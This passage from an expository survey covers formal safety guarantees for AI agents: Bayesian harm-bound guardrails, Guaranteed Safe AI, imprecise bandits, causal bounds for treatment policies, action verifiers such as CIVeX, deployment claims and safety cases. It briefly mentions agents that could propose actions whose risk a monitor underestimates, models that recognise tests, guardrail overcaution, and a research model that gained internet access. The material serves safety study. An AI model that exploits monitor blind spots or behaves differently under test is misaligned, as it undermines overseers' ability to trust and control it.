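3. Imagine that W is the price of a share. Someone buys it at the start and sells if the price ever reaches 1/δ times what they paid. They cannot expect a profit, so the chance of this happening is at most δ. This is *Ville's inequality*.
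4. The price reaches that level exactly when the true theory's posterior falls to δ times its prior. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior therefore never falls below that value, however long the agent runs.

For a prior of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that the true theory's posterior always stays at or above 0.005. The argument does not require independent observations, so it applies to an agent that learns and changes its behaviour. A bound on harm follows:

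true probability of harm ≤ max over theories of (posterior × predicted harm) / (δ × prior of the true theory)

The maximum includes a term for the true theory. As long as that theory's posterior is at least δ times its prior, the term is at least as large as the harm the theory predicts. With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds simultaneously for all times and all proposed actions.

### Caution and usefulness

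With the same numbers, the guardrail divides by 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. A theory with a posterior of 0.0001 that predicts certain harm gives a bound of 0.02, if no other theory gives a higher one. At a posterior of 0.005, the bound is 1, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1. The bound is also about 1 if the leading theory has a posterior close to 1 and predicts only a 0.5% chance of harm. A guardrail that allows at most a 2% risk would block every action for which that theory predicts more than about a 0.01% chance of harm.

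Longer lists of theories make the guardrail more restrictive. With 1,000 theories given equal priors, the guardrail divides by 0.00005, so a theory with a posterior of only 0.00005 can block any action. The designer also has to supply the true theory's prior without knowing which theory is true. The safe choice is the smallest prior on the list, but an infinite list has no smallest prior, so the designer must assume a minimum value for the true theory's prior.

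Bengio and colleagues also prove a sharper bound. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior and shortlists each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all those ranked above it. The bound is the highest probability of harm predicted by any theory on the shortlist. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, the true theory stays on the shortlist with probability at least 1 − δ.

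The table compares the two bounds when the leading theory predicts a one in 100,000 chance of harm, a single rival predicts that harm is certain, and α is just below 0.005.

| Posterior of the rival | Bound from the formula | Bound from the shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.00001 |
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.00001 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 1 |

Evidence lowers the rival's posterior only if the rival predicts observations worse than the true theory does. In the lever example, pulling the left lever never helps the agent tell world H from world F. If both start with probability 0.5, they stay there, and both bounds permanently rule out the right lever. This protects the agent in F, but in H the agent forgoes one unit per pull. Bengio and colleagues list such overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help.

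Both bounds apply to single decisions, so the risks still add up over many actions.

### A test with exploding bandits

Bengio and colleagues tested guardrails on a bandit problem with ten arms. Ten yes-or-no features describe each arm, and a hidden list of ten yes-or-no values determines which features add to its average reward. There are 1,024 possible lists, few enough for exact calculation, and the agent initially considers them equally likely. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is the typical average reward of the best arm, so the agent's goal conflicts with safety by design. Episodes last at most 25 steps, and each guardrail ran for 10,000 episodes.

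A guardrail that used the true theory almost eliminated deaths when it allowed only a small risk per action. Deaths were common when it allowed a 10% risk, as expected, since 25 actions at that risk are fatal 93% of the time. With a guardrail that averaged the theories' predictions, the agent never died at strict limits, but it died often at looser ones and generally earned less than with the guardrail that used the true theory.

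The shortlist guardrail's results depended strongly on α. With α near 0, it kept many theories and rejected almost every action, so both deaths and rewards were low. With α near 1, it rarely rejected anything and deaths were frequent. At values in between, it performed about as well as averaging, sometimes with more deaths and sometimes with fewer.

The theorem covers only the cautious end of this range. Each theory has a prior of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005, and there is no guarantee above about 0.001. In a separate test without a guardrail, the shortlist bound overestimated harm much more often than the theorem requires. But when α was large, it usually underestimated the harm of actions with a true 50% chance of causing an explosion. The experiment therefore supports the theorem but does not show that a guardrail can be both guaranteed and useful.

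### What the proof requires

Besides realizability, the proof requires a *countable* list of theories, meaning one that could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. If the theories include every death rate between 0 and 1, each exact rate can have a prior of zero, and the formula divides by zero. A designer could instead list rates in steps of 0.1%, but the true rate may lie between two of them.

Harm must also be a yes-or-no event to which every theory assigns a probability. Bengio and colleagues consider two theories, one that defines harm by what happens and another that defines it by what the records show. Both make the same predictions as long as the records are accurate, so accurate records cannot distinguish them. A small enough α probably keeps both on the shortlist, so if the first theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper.

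Finally, computing the posteriors is usually intractable for realistic lists. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to approximate them, but the theorem does not cover the resulting errors, and an agent might learn to propose actions whose risk the network underestimates.

### When the true theory is missing

If world F is not on the list and the right lever is harmless under every listed theory, both bounds are zero. The guardrail then allows the pull, even though the first pull is fatal in F.

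Bengio and colleagues give an example with coins, adapted here to patients, in which the posterior never settles. Suppose a drug harms everyone who carries a certain gene. The agent knows which past patients were carriers but cannot test the next one. It starts out considering two theories equally likely, that 10% of people are carriers or that 90% are, when the true share is 50%.

Each non-carrier multiplies the odds in favour of the 10% theory by nine, and each carrier divides them by nine. When non-carriers are ahead by two, the odds are 81 to 1. With δ = 0.05 and α just below 0.025, the 90% theory then drops off the shortlist, leaving a bound of 10% when the true risk is 50%. Since carriers and non-carriers are equally likely to be ahead, the bound is wrong about half the time in the long run. If one of the theories had been true, the chance of the bound ever being wrong would have been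 at most 5%.

### Whether anyone can check the list

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique of these bounds, argues that checking realizability restates the original problem. Someone who knows that the list contains a theory correct wherever harm is possible must already have an adequate model of the world. For an agent in open-ended use, such a model is most of what a safety guarantee was supposed to provide. The paper still calls the theorem valuable because it defines the remaining work precisely.

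The objection is strong for open-ended use, but checking that a list includes the true theory can be easier than identifying that theory. A designer who is in doubt can add more theories, though this makes the agents more cautious, and one list can serve many agents. For a closed machine, engineers may know from its construction that the list is complete. Data can sometimes show that a list is inadequate. In the gene example, a few hundred patients would show that neither 10% nor 90% is close to the true share. But data cannot confirm that a list is complete. For example, no record of the left lever would show that world F was missing.

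For a limited period, the guarantee can survive a list that is only approximately right, contrary to the critique's further claim that it has no fallback in that case. Suppose the true probability of each observation is never more than 1.001 times what some listed theory gives it. Over 1,000 observations, any event is then at most 1.001^1000, or about 2.7, times as likely as that theory implies, so a 5% risk that the theory's posterior falls too far becomes at most 14%. The bound then covers the harm that this theory predicts, so that prediction must also be close to the truth. After 10,000 observations the factor is about 22,000, which puts the limit on the risk above 100%, and the guarantee no longer holds.

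### The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

The guardrail could be one part of a broader proposal by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), co-written by Yoshua Bengio. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes that developers of high-risk AI systems provide a quantitative safety guarantee with three components: a world model; a *safety specification*, which states which effects on the world are acceptable; and a *verifier*, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the model, or proves an upper bound on the probability that it does not.

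Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. Simulators that developers train from data and cannot inspect rank near the bottom. Causal models that experts have fully audited rank higher, followed by models proved consistent with the laws of physics. Specifications that hold in every possible world and need no model rank at the top. A proof that a program never orders more than a set dose comes close to this top level.

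Some specifications are also harder to write than others. Engineers routinely write them for collision avoidance, but "never give harmful advice" is much harder to formalise because whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases.

The main objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a policy that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For ε = 0.1%, this lower bound is 90% after 100 steps but 37% after 1,000. Someone still has to justify the value of ε, which is a milder form of the realizability problem.

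They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated dangerous plans would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This is less convincing, because a system may need to understand only what its own plan involves, whereas a guarantee must cover every relevant effect and use a model that people can trust. Their best reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and an explicit model at least lets other people examine those assumptions.

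The clearest progress since 2024 is in proofs about software, and AI systems now produce these proofs much faster. *Containment Verification* (2026) applies them to the software that connects an AI system to the outside world. It proves that this software enforces the safety rules whatever the AI system outputs. The proof therefore doesn't require a model of the AI system, but a rule about patients' survival would still require a model of the patients.

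### Sets of probabilities instead of one true theory

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a world model could specify a set of possible behaviours for each person and that the verifier should check all of them. Bengio and colleagues similarly hope for bounds that need only partial theories.

When an environment contains other learners, a complete theory may be impossible. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may not belong to it. If both players use such strategies, at least one of them assumes something false.

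A *credal set* is a set of probability distributions that describes what someone knows without choosing among them. The idea belongs to the theory of imprecise probabilities, which has a long history (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Imprecise Probabilities*, 2014). *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) illustrates it with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People usually pay less for a bet on the second urn, whichever colour they bet on. No single probability explains this, because the values of a bet that pays $100 on red and one that pays $100 on black would have to add up to $100, so they couldn't both be worth less than $50. Someone who thinks the chance of red is between 40% and 60%, and values each bet by its worst case, would pay $40 for either.

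In Kosoy's *imprecise bandits*, each hypothesis assigns every arm a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions over outcomes. In each round, the agent picks an arm and an adversary picks any distribution from that arm's set. The adversary can change its choice between rounds and respond to the agent's past choices. One of the hypotheses considered must still be true, but its credal sets only have to include the distributions the adversary picks, without predicting which ones.

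The agent's benchmark is the best average reward that someone who knew the true hypothesis could guarantee against the adversary. For example, an agent might set a city's traffic lights while drivers choose unpredictably between the beach and the cinema.

| Setting | Wait on beach road | Wait on cinema road | Worst average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour the beach | 10 seconds | 50 seconds | 50 seconds |
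| Favour the cinema | 50 seconds | 10 seconds | 50 seconds |
| Balanced | 25 seconds | 25 seconds | 25 seconds |

The benchmark is 25 seconds. If everyone goes to the beach every day, an agent that keeps the balanced setting has no regret, although another setting would have cut the wait to 10 seconds.

A more specific hypothesis can raise the standard. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, point out that several hypotheses can be true at once, and that an agent with low regret for all of them must nearly match the best benchmark among them. If the list also includes a true hypothesis that nine in ten drivers go to the beach on average, the benchmark becomes 14 seconds. The least specific hypothesis, that anything can happen, is always true, so including it guarantees realizability. However, its benchmark is 50 seconds if all the waits in the table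 are possible on either road.

### Regret and computation

Kosoy's algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the results so far. It picks the one with the highest guaranteed reward and plays that hypothesis's best arm until the results are enough to narrow the set substantially. Its regret over N rounds is of order √N, up to logarithmic factors. No algorithm can achieve a better order for the whole class.

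The constants can be large. In one of Kosoy's examples, a doctor adjusts a patient's drugs every month. Two symptoms follow known formulas with five unknown constants specific to the patient, and a third is unpredictable. If we ignore unspecified constants and logarithms, the bound falls below the largest possible loss only after about 470,000 months. The algorithm may do far better than its bound, but the bound gives no useful guarantee for a single patient. Appel and Kosoy reduce the bound's dependence on the number of dimensions from quadratic to linear. They also extend the approach to reinforcement learning in repeated episodes, but do not provide an efficient algorithm.

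These results for bandits require each credal set to fix certain averages exactly, such as the total number of trips. Constraining the averages with inequalities instead can make learning much harder. For one family of such problems in D dimensions, Kosoy proves that regret must grow roughly as N^((D−3)/(D−1)), which approaches linear growth as D increases.

Kosoy and Pathak give a polynomial-time algorithm with regret of order √N for the case where rewards are linear and both the arms and the outcomes form balls in ordinary space. Small changes make the problem *NP-hard*, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. One such change replaces the ball of outcomes with the set of probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes, which is the natural way to describe a patient who either has a symptom or does not. Finding the best arm is then hard even when the true hypothesis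 is known.

These algorithms judge each hypothesis by its worst outcome, then act as if the most favorable hypothesis were true. Given worlds H and F, such an algorithm would pull the right lever first, because H offers a better outcome. Like the regret bounds in earlier sections, these guarantees suit losses that an agent can recover from, such as a day of bad traffic. Bengio and colleagues' guardrail would block the agent from pulling the lever as long as F was among the hypotheses it considered.

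## Deciding whether to act or deploy when effects are only partly identified

People can sometimes make a sound decision even when the evidence does not identify an action's exact effect. Switching to a new policy is justified if its worst possible result, given the evidence, is better than the current policy's result.

### When a bound is enough

In the earlier example of Manski's bounds, giving the drug to everyone would save at least 45% of patients, the share who received it and survived, and at most 85%. Suppose that another hospital with the same kind of patients follows a different policy, and a trial has shown that 40% of patients survive under it. The hospital should switch to giving everyone the drug, even though nobody knows where between 45% and 85% the survival rate would fall. If the current policy saved 50%, the same records would not show which policy is better.

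Sampling error makes the bound less certain. If treated survivors make up 45% of n records, the one-sided 95% lower limit on their true share is about 0.45 − 1.645√(0.45 × 0.55/n).

| Records | 95% lower limit | If the current policy saves 40% | If it saves 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.37 | Undecided | Undecided |
| 1,000 | 0.42 | Switch | Undecided |
| 10,000 | 0.44 | Switch | Undecided |
| Unlimited | 0.45 | Switch | Undecided |

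About 270 records are enough to justify switching from a policy that saves 40% of patients, but no number of records is enough if the current policy saves 50%. The trial also has sampling error. If the trial and the records each covered 1,000 patients, the 95% lower limit on the advantage of switching from the 40% policy would be about 1.4 percentage points, so the hospital should still switch.

In the undecided case, the choice depends on the decision rule. A hospital that compares worst cases keeps the current policy, because survival could be as low as 45% with the drug but is no lower than 50% without it. Charles Manski has instead recommended minimising the largest possible regret, which is the shortfall from the better option. Switching could lower survival by 5 percentage points, while staying could forgo a gain of 35. If the hospital gives the drug to a random share p of patients,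 its largest possible regret is the greater of 0.05p and 0.35(1 − p), which is smallest when p is 7/8. Randomising would also produce the data to settle the question, but in the meantime survival could be up to 4.4 points lower than under the better option.

### Improving on the doctors who produced the records

Hospitals more often want to improve on the doctors whose choices are in the records. In the example, those doctors' patients survived 55% of the time, so the new policy's lower bound of 45% does not justify replacing them. No set of records could justify that on its own, because the lower bound counts only successes among patients who received the treatment the new policy would choose, and these cannot outnumber all the successes in the records.

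Joshi, Zhang and Bareinboim, in *Towards Safe Policy Learning under Partial Identifiability*, therefore combine records with randomised trials. They consider policies that depend on two sets of patient characteristics, C1 and C2. The records contain both, but hidden factors may have influenced the doctors' choices. One trial recorded only C1 and another only C2. Even unlimited data from all three sources do not identify how well a policy that uses both would do. Their objective is

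max over policies π of [min over models M of E_π(Y; M)] − E(Y)

where M ranges over every causal model that fits the data, E_π(Y; M) is the policy's success rate in that model, and E(Y) is the doctors' success rate.

To bound the inner minimum, they derive four lower limits on the success of each treatment for each kind of patient and use the highest. One combines the records with the trial that recorded C1:

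P(Y=1, c1, c2 | do(x)) ≥ P(Y=1, c1 | do(x)) − P(Y=1, x, c1, other c2) − P(not x, c1, other c2)

The trial gives the total successes of treatment x among patients with C1 = c1. Successes among those with a value of C2 other than c2 can only come from patients who succeeded with x in the records, or patients who did not receive x, whose response to it is unknown. Subtracting both groups from the total leaves successes that must belong to patients with c1 and c2.

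In one of their examples, put in medical terms, 90% of patients are young and, independently, 90% have high blood pressure. Treatment 0 works for young patients with high blood pressure and old patients without it, and treatment 1 works for everyone else. The doctors in effect choose by tossing a coin, but the learner does not know this.

Young patients with high blood pressure make up 81% of all patients. Half of them received treatment 0 and recovered, so the records alone show that treatment 0 succeeds in this group for at least 40.5% of all patients. In the trial that recorded age, treatment 0 succeeded for young patients who made up 81% of all patients. At most 4.5% could have been young patients without high blood pressure, so at least 76.5% were young patients with it. Adding the best limits for all four kinds of patient gives the success rate that each combination of data can guarantee.

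| Data | Guaranteed success rate of the best policy |
|---|---|
| Records alone | 50%, the same as the doctors |
| Both trials, without records | 80% |
| Records and the trial that recorded age | 90% |
| Records and both trials | 98% |

The best policy would in fact succeed every time. Joshi and colleagues prove that their limit for each treatment and kind of patient cannot be tightened without further assumptions.

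Their algorithm has three steps.

1. It estimates the four lower limits for each patient in the records and each treatment.
2. It keeps the highest of the four as that treatment's value for that patient.
3. It adjusts a small neural network to choose treatments with the highest average value.

Joshi and colleagues describe the resulting policy as guaranteed to do at least as well as the doctors. That is true only if the policy's worst-case value is at least as high as the doctors' success rate. The algorithm returns the best policy it finds whether or not this condition holds, so a user must check it and leave the doctors in charge if it fails.

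The guarantee also assumes that the limits are known exactly, and Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that they do not address the statistical problem of estimating them. Choosing the highest of several noisy estimates tends to give too high a value. In one simulation with 1,000 samples from each source, an estimated lower limit on success without treatment reached 100%, although the simulation's equations imply a true rate of about 50%. This simulation also used continuous characteristics, whereas the theory covers only those with finitely many values. An estimated lower limit above the true value cannot support a safety claim, even though the learned policy still outperformed the simulated doctors.

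They also used data from the International Stroke Trial, which tested aspirin. They selected patients by age, sex, blood pressure and level of consciousness, then hid level of consciousness from the learner. The learned policies led to better six-month survival than the policy in the data, and the choice of limits made little difference. But the trial had randomised treatment, and the selection did not depend on it. The selection changed the mix of patients without creating hidden confounding, so this experiment did not test the method for its main purpose.

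### A safety certificate when some variables are hidden

A treatment policy of this kind makes one decision per patient, but an agent such as a self-driving car makes many, and an early decision can make a later accident unavoidable. *Safety Certificate against Latent Variables with Partially Unidentifiable Dynamics* (Jing and Nakahira, 2025) gives a rule for checking each action while an agent runs.

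The main example is a road whose slipperiness human drivers could see but the controller cannot. The drivers' records are therefore confounded, like the doctors' records in the example of the invented disease.

The certificate relies on a reference policy. Let V be the probability that the car stays safe until the end if the reference policy takes over now. Let Q(u) be the same probability if the controller takes action u first and the reference policy takes over afterwards. The *invariance condition* permits an action only if

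Q(u) ≥ V

V is the average of Q over the actions that the reference policy might choose, so at least one action always meets the condition. For example, if the reference policy is equally likely to choose each of three actions with Q of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, then V is 0.90. The controller may take either of the two safer actions but not the third.

The proof is short.

1. Each permitted action leaves the expected value of V at least as high as before.
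2. Set V to zero permanently after any failure. At the end, V is then 1 if the car stayed safe throughout and 0 if it did not, so its expected value is the probability of staying safe.
3. If V starts above 1 − ε, the controller therefore stays safe for the whole run with probability at least 1 − ε.

The guarantee requires a reference policy that is already safe enough from the starting state. It also assumes that the hidden factor depends only on the current visible state, not on its own past. A lasting hidden trait, such as some patients' resistance in the invented disease, would violate this assumption unless the visible state revealed it.

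The controller must also be able to learn Q from the records. Jing and Nakahira show how to do this when the records include a variable that carries the action's whole effect and that the hidden factor does not affect directly, like the drug concentration in the earlier adjustment formula. Other causal methods can use different measurements. The dynamics are "partially unidentifiable" because nobody can recover how the hidden factor behaves, but the effect of actions on the visible state must still be identifiable. If the data gave only a range for each Q, a cautious controller would have to compare an action's lowest possible Q with the highest possible V, and it might find no action that passed.

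Small errors in Q add up. If every estimate can be wrong by 0.01, a permitted action may lower the true safety probability by 0.02. Over ten steps, the loss could reach 0.2.

That equals the entire risk allowed in Jing and Nakahira's test, which simulated a car under an alternating speed limit for ten steps with ε = 0.2. Across 100 simulations of 100 runs each, their controller met its target, while a standard method that used the drivers' records directly did not. But they gave the controller an unbiased estimate of Q, so the test shows that the certificate works once the causal problem is solved, not how well it works with a Q learned from limited data.

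*Barrier Certificates for Unknown Systems with Latent States and Polynomial Dynamics* (Lefringhausen, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) takes a Bayesian approach to a similar problem. Its certificates need a prior over possible systems, which raises the question of realizability again.

### Execute, reject, experiment or abstain

AI agents based on language models now change databases, restart services and delete files. Software usually checks whether such an action is well formed and permitted, but not whether it will have the intended effect. Rovai (2026), in *CIVeX*, proposes a verifier that treats each action as an intervention and requires a certificate before the agent may carry it out. The certificate contains:

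- a causal graph and a list of assumptions;
- an argument that the effect is identifiable, which a machine can check;
- an estimate of the effect and its one-sided 95% lower limit;
- a digital fingerprint of the data;
- a limit on the potential harm.

If the effect is identifiable, CIVeX executes the action when the lower limit of the estimated effect is at least zero and the cost is acceptable, and otherwise rejects it. If the effect is not identifiable, CIVeX requests an experiment when the action is low-cost and reversible, and otherwise abstains. In one example, an agent proposes adding an index to a database. After adjustment for how often people read and write the data, the estimated saving is 3.10 milliseconds, with a lower limit of 2.85, so CIVeX executes the action. If the graph also included a hidden common cause of the decision and the saving, CIVeX would first request an experiment.

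The certificate concerns only the average effect, so an action that usually saves time but occasionally destroys the database could pass. The limit on harm might catch such an action, but in the example that limit is just the action's cost.

If the graph and the statistics are correct, the probability that a proposed action is harmful *and* CIVeX executes it is at most 5%. The share of executed actions that are harmful can be much higher. Suppose 900 of 1,000 proposed actions are harmful, and CIVeX executes 45 of them along with 50 beneficial ones. Then 4.5% of the proposed actions are both harmful and executed, but 47% of the executed actions are harmful.

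Rovai tested CIVeX on 1,890 simulated instances of six kinds of software task. Hidden confounding was moderate in 1,050 instances and strong enough to reverse an action's apparent effect in the other 840. About half the actions were harmful. The table gives the percentage of all instances in which each method executed a harmful or a beneficial action.

| Method | Moderate: harmful | Moderate: beneficial | Strong: harmful | Strong: beneficial |
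|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge | 0 | 49.7 | 0 | 54.5 |
| CIVeX | 0 | 29.6 | 0 | 39.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, reasoning step by step | 0.2 | 29.6 | 0 | 20.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning step by step | 2.3 | 28.2 | 1.0 | 28.0 |
| Check that trusts the raw association | 0 | 49.7 | 28.3 | 6.9 |

The naive check was perfect under moderate confounding, where CIVeX missed many beneficial actions, but it usually chose wrongly under strong confounding. Anthropic has since released more capable models than the two in the table, and the newer models might do better.

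Under strong confounding, CIVeX outperformed a method that always refuses to act only because it could run experiments. Without them, it executed no actions. The simulation provided a perfect randomised trial whenever CIVeX requested one, which Rovai notes is not a realistic model of the burden of exploration.

By the rule of three, no harmful executions in 1,890 independent instances would put the rate of harm below 0.16%. But Rovai generated the instances in seven batches and recommends a more cautious limit of 43%, calculated by counting each batch as one observation.

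Rovai also applied CIVeX to data from an online shop and reports no harmful executions. However, the published figures imply that it approved nothing, because its accuracy of 56.2% is exactly the share of items for which refusal was correct.

CIVeX's main weakness is that it does not check the causal graph it is given. Rovai tested errors in the graph by marking some measured confounders as hidden. This error makes CIVeX more cautious, and in the test it executed fewer beneficial actions but still no harmful ones. Omitting a real hidden confounder is dangerous, because CIVeX would then certify a biased estimate, and more data would increase its confidence in that estimate.

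CIVeX can also take several graphs and execute an action only if it passes under all of them. That protects against a wrong graph as long as the true one is included, but the evaluation used only one graph at a time. Rovai suggests that experts propose graphs and that developers check them against experimental data, repeating the check when the data change.

### What a deployment claim must state

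A claim that an agent is safe to deploy can be checked only if it specifies where it applies, what supports it and when it expires. For the hospital that switches to giving everyone the drug, a complete claim might look like this.

| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Result | Survival will be no lower than under the current policy |
| Environment class | Adults with the disease at this hospital, with the present admission rules and standard of care |
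| Evidence | 1,000 records, including 450 treated survivors, and a trial that fixed current survival at 40% |
| Assumptions | The patients in the records come from the same population and respond to the drug in the same way |
| Horizon | The next 12 months, with no change to the policy |
| Error probability | At most 5% that this procedure approves a policy that is worse than the current one |
| Grounds for withdrawal | 68 or fewer survivors among the first 200 patients, or a change in admissions or care |

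The claim does not assume that doctors' reasons for choosing treatments are all on record, because the bound allows for any hidden confounding.

The threshold is 68 because, if true survival were at least 40%, the chance of 68 or fewer survivors among 200 patients would be below 5%. The check would detect a fall to 30% about nine times in ten, but a fall to 35% only about four times in ten. If staff looked at the results after every patient, they would need a stricter threshold, because each look is another chance of a false alarm.

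When harm is irreversible, deaths are a poor signal because they come too late, so the grounds for withdrawing a claim should include earlier signs that an assumption has failed. In the lever example, engineers could withdraw the claim as soon as an inspector found the interlock loose.

The horizon matters because small risks accumulate over time. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, study systems that the checker knows only through samples. They consider guarantees over longer horizons generally infeasible there, so they certify one step at a time and repeat the procedure. A one-step certificate cannot by itself support the claim about 12 months.

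A learning agent changes its policy, so the example claim would no longer apply after the first update. A developer could freeze the policy and make a new claim for each version. Alternatively, the claim could cover only properties that a fixed part of the program enforces regardless of what the agent learns, such as a maximum dose.

### How developers argue for safety

Some AI developers have begun to write *safety cases*, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system's risks are acceptable. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that matching the rigour of those industries is difficult,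 because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes three stages for a model: research, use by staff and public release, with a review before the model moves to the next stage. During research, the company trains models in *sandboxes*, closed environments without live internet access. Before and during staff use, it tests the model's alignment and closely monitors its behaviour. For public release, it adds protection against misuse.

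A sandbox restricts the class of environments in which a model can act. If a model cannot reach the internet, it cannot do harm through it, whatever its goals are. This safety claim depends on the sandbox, which engineers can inspect and partly prove correct. Developers still need to specify when they would withdraw the claim. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access.

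OpenAI can also stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This limits how long harm can continue after someone notices it, but doesn't make the harm less likely to happen. A model that takes ten actions a second could take up to 350 more before stopping.

Releasing a model in stages provides evidence about how people use it while exposing fewer of them to its mistakes. But each stage changes the environment and increases the number of uses. Suppose staff use a model a million times without serious harm. By the rule of three, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of serious harm is about three in a million, which could mean as many as 3,000 cases a day if the public used the model a billion times a day. That limit also assumes that the public uses the model as staff do, but some members of the public will deliberately try to misuse it.

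The error probability is the hardest part of the claim for a developer to supply. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches its "High" capability threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. The framework does not express this standard as a probability, so outsiders cannot calculate how much evidence would meet it. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee provides oversight. This process identifies who is responsible for the decision, but people applying the standard to the same evidence could still disagree.

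A numerical threshold would not be enough on its own. A developer could report a 1% risk based on tests that the model recognises as tests, or on a list of threats that omits the most important one. Stating the assumptions next to the number would let others challenge them.

Finally, a developer must be able to withdraw a model when there are grounds to do so. A company can stop serving a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall downloaded copies of a model whose weights it has published.
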